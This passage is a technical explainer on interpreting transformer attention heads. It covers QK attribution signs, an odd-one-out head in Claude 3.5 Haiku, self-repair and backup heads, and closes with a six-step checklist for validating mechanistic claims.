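A key in the negative condition can have a positive score. The sum of the diagonal entries of each matrix is the average dot product in that condition. If the averages are 5 for matches and 2 for mismatches, the difference of +3 means a match raises the score compared with a mismatch. In a discordance head, where yellow lowers the score for "banana", the difference would be negative if the researcher defined the correct colour as the match. You cannot get the sign of the difference from the strengths of the singular directions, because they are never negative.

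The choice of mismatches acts as a kind of baseline, since comparing fruits with animals may isolate something different from comparing them with vehicles. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that people define the features in their method and that the model may use different units. When they trained small attention heads on known features, heads with enough dimensions split the features into independent parts, while heads with too few compressed the features together, so parts of different features interacted. In Llama 3.1-8B, swapping the category components of two keys moved much, but not all, of the attention from one item to the other, which suggests the head also used features the method had not found.

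Signed contributions enter only when Lee and colleagues divide a score among the parts of the query. Because any overlap goes to the part they remove first, the order can reverse a sign. Take a query of (2, -1) and a key of (1, 1), whose dot product is +1. Let feature F lie along (1, 0) and feature G along (1, 1):

| Removed first | F | G | Remainder | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | +2 | -1 | 0 | +1 |
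| G | +1.5 | +1 | -1.5 | +1 |

Lee and colleagues removed the feature with fewer dimensions first. An analyst can check for this problem by running the division in both orders.

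## What a sign reveals about a mechanism

Even if a term in an attention score stays positive under every sensible choice of dictionary, baseline and order of division, an analyst might draw conclusions of very different strength from its sign. The weakest is that the term raised the score on this prompt. A stronger conclusion is that the feature changed the model's behaviour, such as which word it produced. The strongest is that the head generally performs some function, including in texts the analyst has never examined.

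Expanding the attention score is enough to support a claim about the score. A claim about behaviour requires an intervention, because a higher score may not move much attention, the attended position may hold nothing useful, or later layers may undo the effect. A claim about function also requires tests on varied inputs, including some that could prove it wrong. For example, steering the concordance and discordance heads flipped the answer about the banana. This was good evidence about behaviour on that prompt, but it did not show what those heads do in ordinary text.

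### A head that attends to the odd one out

In May 2026, Luger and colleagues described a head in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku that attended mostly between names of places, but also between some names of people and sports teams. In one text it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", which was puzzling because Kidd is best known as a Net. The researchers therefore wrote sentences with one item that didn't belong. From "Madrid", the head attended to Messi rather than to Modrić, who had played for Real Madrid. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

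Luger and colleagues then generated 185 sentences that each named five cities and stated that all five were in one country, although one was in another. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. A head with no preference would do this about 20 percent of the time. They call the behaviour same-set suppression.

They found the same relationship in the head's query and key vectors. They computed a query vector for each country and a key vector for each city from short phrases, then subtracted the average query and the average key. The cosine similarity, where -1 means opposite directions, averaged -0.47 between a country and its own cities and +0.01 between a country and cities elsewhere. The head's matrices create this opposition, since a country and its cities had a similarity of +0.17 in the residual stream. The foreign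 city therefore seems to win the competition mainly because the head lowers the scores of the other four.

The Ivory Coast example mentioned earlier seems different because its largest term was positive, meaning it raised the attention score. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87. QK attribution showed that the largest term paired an Ivory Coast feature on the query side with a Zambian feature on the key side. "A" has nothing to do with Zambia, but an earlier head had attended from it to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written Zambian features at the position of "a".

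The positive term is consistent with a response to mismatch because the two countries differ. Subtracting the averages removes any general attraction the head has between places, which may explain why such a pair can have a positive term even though the similarity for mismatched places was close to zero. For example, if that attraction added 2 to every pair of places and a shared country subtracted 3, Ivory Coast with Zambia would score +2 and Zambia with Zambia would score -1. The general attraction is a guess, but it would also explain why places dominate the head's attention.

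If the head responds to mismatch, replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia should reduce the attention to "a". The weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08, and it was 0.10 with Lusaka, the Zambian capital. The other 51 African countries gave a median of 0.27, which supports the idea that a match with Zambia suppresses attention. But that median is 0.60 below the weight for Ivory Coast, about three times its distance from the weight for Zambia, so a mismatch of countries explains only part of the original weight. Selection may explain some of the rest, since people tend to investigate examples with unusually strong attention. The replacement also changes everything that depends on the country's name, so it does not isolate the one pair of features.

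Luger and colleagues call their account partial for a different reason. When they went back to the head's examples from ordinary text, some did not involve places. Others showed attention between places in the same region with no odd one out, and many were hard to classify. They think they have isolated one part of what the head does with places.

The direction of the mismatch also varies. In the test sentences, a country attended to a city that did not fit, whereas in the Zambia passage the country that did not fit attended to a position that did. Luger and colleagues treat both as cases of one broader behaviour. They may be right, but a description that covers either direction is easier to satisfy. All of this evidence is about where the head attends, so it does not show how the head affects the model's next word.

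### Correct attributions and wrong generalisations

Another head in the same work shows how an explanation can be right on every example examined and still fail elsewhere. The model's tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into "1" and a three-digit remainder, and the head attends from the remainder to the "1". On individual examples, QK attribution paired a feature for the remainder with a feature for "1", as one would expect if the head did this for all such years. When Luger and colleagues tried every year in a fixed prompt, they found strong attention only for years from 1000 to 1986. The attribution terms on the earlier examples were correct, but neither they nor the attention patterns had revealed this limit.

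The same head also connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and attends from one line break to the previous one. Earlier work had studied only its role in measuring line width. The researchers plotted the head's activations and found that the three behaviours formed separate clusters, so they are fairly confident that the head has three unrelated functions.

Luger and colleagues' best guess is that a head known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions has one general function, which is to find content that the model is about to repeat. None of the texts on which the head was most active contained a multiple-choice question. It also attended to relevant content in sentiment classification and in dialogue, each time through a different set of features. Many of these features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, yet the head's key matrix maps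 them close together. Luger and colleagues are not fully convinced, because they have no description of the function precise enough for an example to contradict it.

*Copy Suppression* gave such a description of L10H7, general enough to also cover negative heads that separate studies had found on name completion and repeated text. A simplified test of the weights used each token's output direction as a query and compared it with the keys of every token in the vocabulary. For 96 percent of tokens, the token's own key scored highest. GPT-2 small uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens, so the head might have been matching similar vectors. McDougall and colleagues repeated the test with input representations for both queries and keys and found much weaker matching. But even a nearly perfect result on the weights can be a poor guide to what a head does in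 context. Real queries contain more than a single clean prediction, and attention recomputed from predictions alone recovered only 25 percent of the head's effect.

Luger and colleagues acknowledge that their case studies looked only at single pairs of positions, which could not reveal a general rule based on keys competing for attention. Their example is a head that attends to one kind of token if it is present and to another kind otherwise. If such a head gives a name a score of 6, a pronoun 3 and one other word 0, the pronoun receives 5 percent of the attention. Without the name, the pronoun receives 95 percent, although every term in its score is the same. ACC++ does compare all the keys of one query, and its removal tests support the signals it selects, but an analyst could discover this rule only by comparing prompts with and without a name.

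### When a feature's label is misleading

The sign of an attribution can be correct even when the explanation based on it is wrong. The claim "the Zambian feature raised the score" depends on the feature's label as well as the number. If the feature responded to southern Africa in general, the term would still be positive, but the head would be comparing regions rather than countries. Swapping in other countries helps to test this, because a regional feature should also lead to low attention from Zambia's neighbours.

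In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the long debate over whether attention explains a model's decisions. They distinguish plausible explanations, which match what people expect, from faithful ones, which correctly predict the effects of interventions. Verbal labels make almost any explanation more plausible without making it more faithful.

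*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) compared labels with measured effects in four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. The researchers searched each model's weights for neurons and other directions that strongly promoted or suppressed words such as "true", "false" and "lie". In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the total effect on the verdict. Other directions with equally readable labels had no effect or worked against the correct verdict for both true and false statements.

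One neuron in Llama-3-8B made a slightly negative net contribution to correct verdicts, even though its direction lowers the scores of "lie", "lies" and "lying", which might suggest that it helps the model recognise true statements. One reason for the mismatch is that activations in these models can be negative, in which case the direction raises the score of "lie" instead. Features from the usual sparse autoencoders avoid this problem because their activations are never negative. However, a list of the words a feature promotes still describes only its direct effect on the output, and later layers may use the feature for something else.

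### Self-repair

Interventions have a problem of their own. When a researcher removes one component, later components often change in ways that make up for part of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct contribution}$$

Suppose a head contributes +0.5 directly to the logit of the right word, and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. The attribution of +0.5 is still correct, because it measures what the head's output added directly, while the removal measures the total effect, including the resulting changes in the rest of the model.

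The effect can be large. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers from Google DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 factual prompts. When they removed layers in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70 percent of the answer's lost logit. Some of this recovery came from later attention layers raising the logit more, and some from feed-forward layers lowering it less than before.

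*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, July 2026) provides evidence about individual heads from the name-completion task described earlier. When the researchers removed GPT-2 small's three main name mover heads, the right name's lead over the other fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from +0.57 to +1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times the summed damage of removing each separately. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the backups at their normal outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57. So the backups were maintaining the behaviour after the name movers were removed, and the small effect of the first removal was not evidence against the name movers' positive attributions.

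Self-repair also means that a head with a contribution near zero may still matter. Gong and colleagues proved that a completely dormant backup and a useless component can have the same activation, gradient and removal effect in the intact model. To find backups, they ranked heads by how much the effect of removing each one grew after they removed the name movers. This separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied task. The ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

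#### Repair on ordinary text

In February 2024, Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models when they removed single heads and ran the models on ordinary training text. The self-repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a head that directly supported the right word raised that word's logit. The head's total effect and direct contribution then have opposite signs, and both measurements can be correct.

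Some of the repair doesn't involve other heads. If a removed head's output pointed in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, the stream becomes shorter without it. The final normalisation layer then divides by a smaller length, which amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this restores around 30 percent of a head's direct contribution across many layers, though they consider the figure rough. This rescaling can't explain the backups in GPT-2 small, because Gong and colleagues identified them even more accurately (0.983) after freezing the normalisation.

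A head can also compensate for itself through softmax. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) describes two keys that each receive half the attention and carry the same value. If that value is 1, each key contributes +0.5 to the output. Removing either key's score moves all the attention to the other key, so the output remains 1. The derivative with respect to each score is also zero, because neither value differs from the average. Only removing both scores reveals that the model depended on them. Edin and colleagues therefore recalculate the gradient with a flatter softmax, so that keys with different values have more influence on it.

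#### Backup or counterweight

Ahmad and colleagues, writing in October 2026, dispute the idea that components switch on to repair damage. They argue that the later components were already responding to the signal before anyone removed it. They express a later component's contribution as

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the earlier signal. It is 1 in normal operation, 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes true from false statements, and -1 when it takes the value for the opposite case. A component with a negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight. If its own part is 0 and $\gamma$ is -1, it contributes -1 normally and 0 when the signal is gone. The rise from -1 to 0 looks like repair, but the component followed the same rule throughout.

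Of the 81 directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to results at three signal strengths predicted the results at two intermediate strengths fairly well. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. But most of the evidence comes from one true-or-false task and directions chosen for their readable labels, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere.

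This account also allows backups to contribute positively before the removal. An own part of 1.68 and a $\gamma$ of -1.11 would reproduce the rise that Gong and colleagues measured, from +0.57 to +1.68. But two measurements can't distinguish a linear response from a switch, because either can fit any two points. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups' contribution grew as they removed more of the name movers, which fits a gradual response better than a single switch but doesn't establish that the response is linear.

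How a researcher removes a signal also matters. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. Setting it to the midpoint, 3, for both statements removes the difference. Setting it to 0 puts it three times as far below the midpoint as the false statement does, which amounts to a strong push towards "false". Ahmad and colleagues point out that zeroing an activation, replacing it with an average and copying it from another text therefore remove different amounts of signal, and the amount can vary from prompt to prompt.

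Researchers should not assume self-repair whenever an attribution fails a test. If self-repair is the cause, freezing later components will increase the damage. If the damage stays small, the small effect needs another explanation.

### Checks before claiming a mechanism

The six checks below are listed roughly in order of effort and use the Ivory Coast term as an example. The first may be enough to support a claim about one score, but a claim about a head's general function requires all six.

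1. Name the quantity. The Ivory Coast term is part of one head's attention score before softmax, so its sign is not the sign of an effect on the attention weight or the output. The public code from Luger and colleagues calculates three of its summary measures for each head from attention scores and the others from attention weights, so even plots in the same viewer can show different quantities.

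2. Compare keys. Calculate the same term at every key available to the query, then subtract the attention-weighted average. In the Zambia passage, this could help explain why "Ivory" attended to "a" rather than to "chikumbuso", where one would also expect Zambian features.

3. Follow the value. Choose an output, preferably the difference between two logits, and calculate what the head carries to it from the attended position. A head can attend strongly to "a" and still contribute almost nothing to the next word.

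4. Vary the baseline. Compared with Zambia, Ivory Coast raises the attention weight by 0.79. Compared with the median of the other African countries, it raises it by 0.60. The sign is the same in both comparisons, but anyone who reports the size has to say which one they used.

5. Intervene, after writing down the expected direction of the change. Here the most specific test would weaken the Zambian features at "a" only where this head computes its key, and compare the result with weakening other features by a similar amount. Record the change in attention as well as the change in output. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding replacement with zeros or freezing the normalisation. If the output barely changes, freeze the later heads or remove suspected backups as well, since leave-one-out tests can miss components that replace each other.

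6. Test on new inputs. State the rule precisely enough that an example could contradict it, and try the whole range it covers, as Luger and colleagues did with the years. Then look at text that nobody selected to illustrate the rule. For the models that Lin and Chanin cover on Neuronpedia, analysts can download each head's measurements and example sequences, which come from a general text collection. Testing their own sentences in the viewer takes more work, because the public code leaves that part for users to build.
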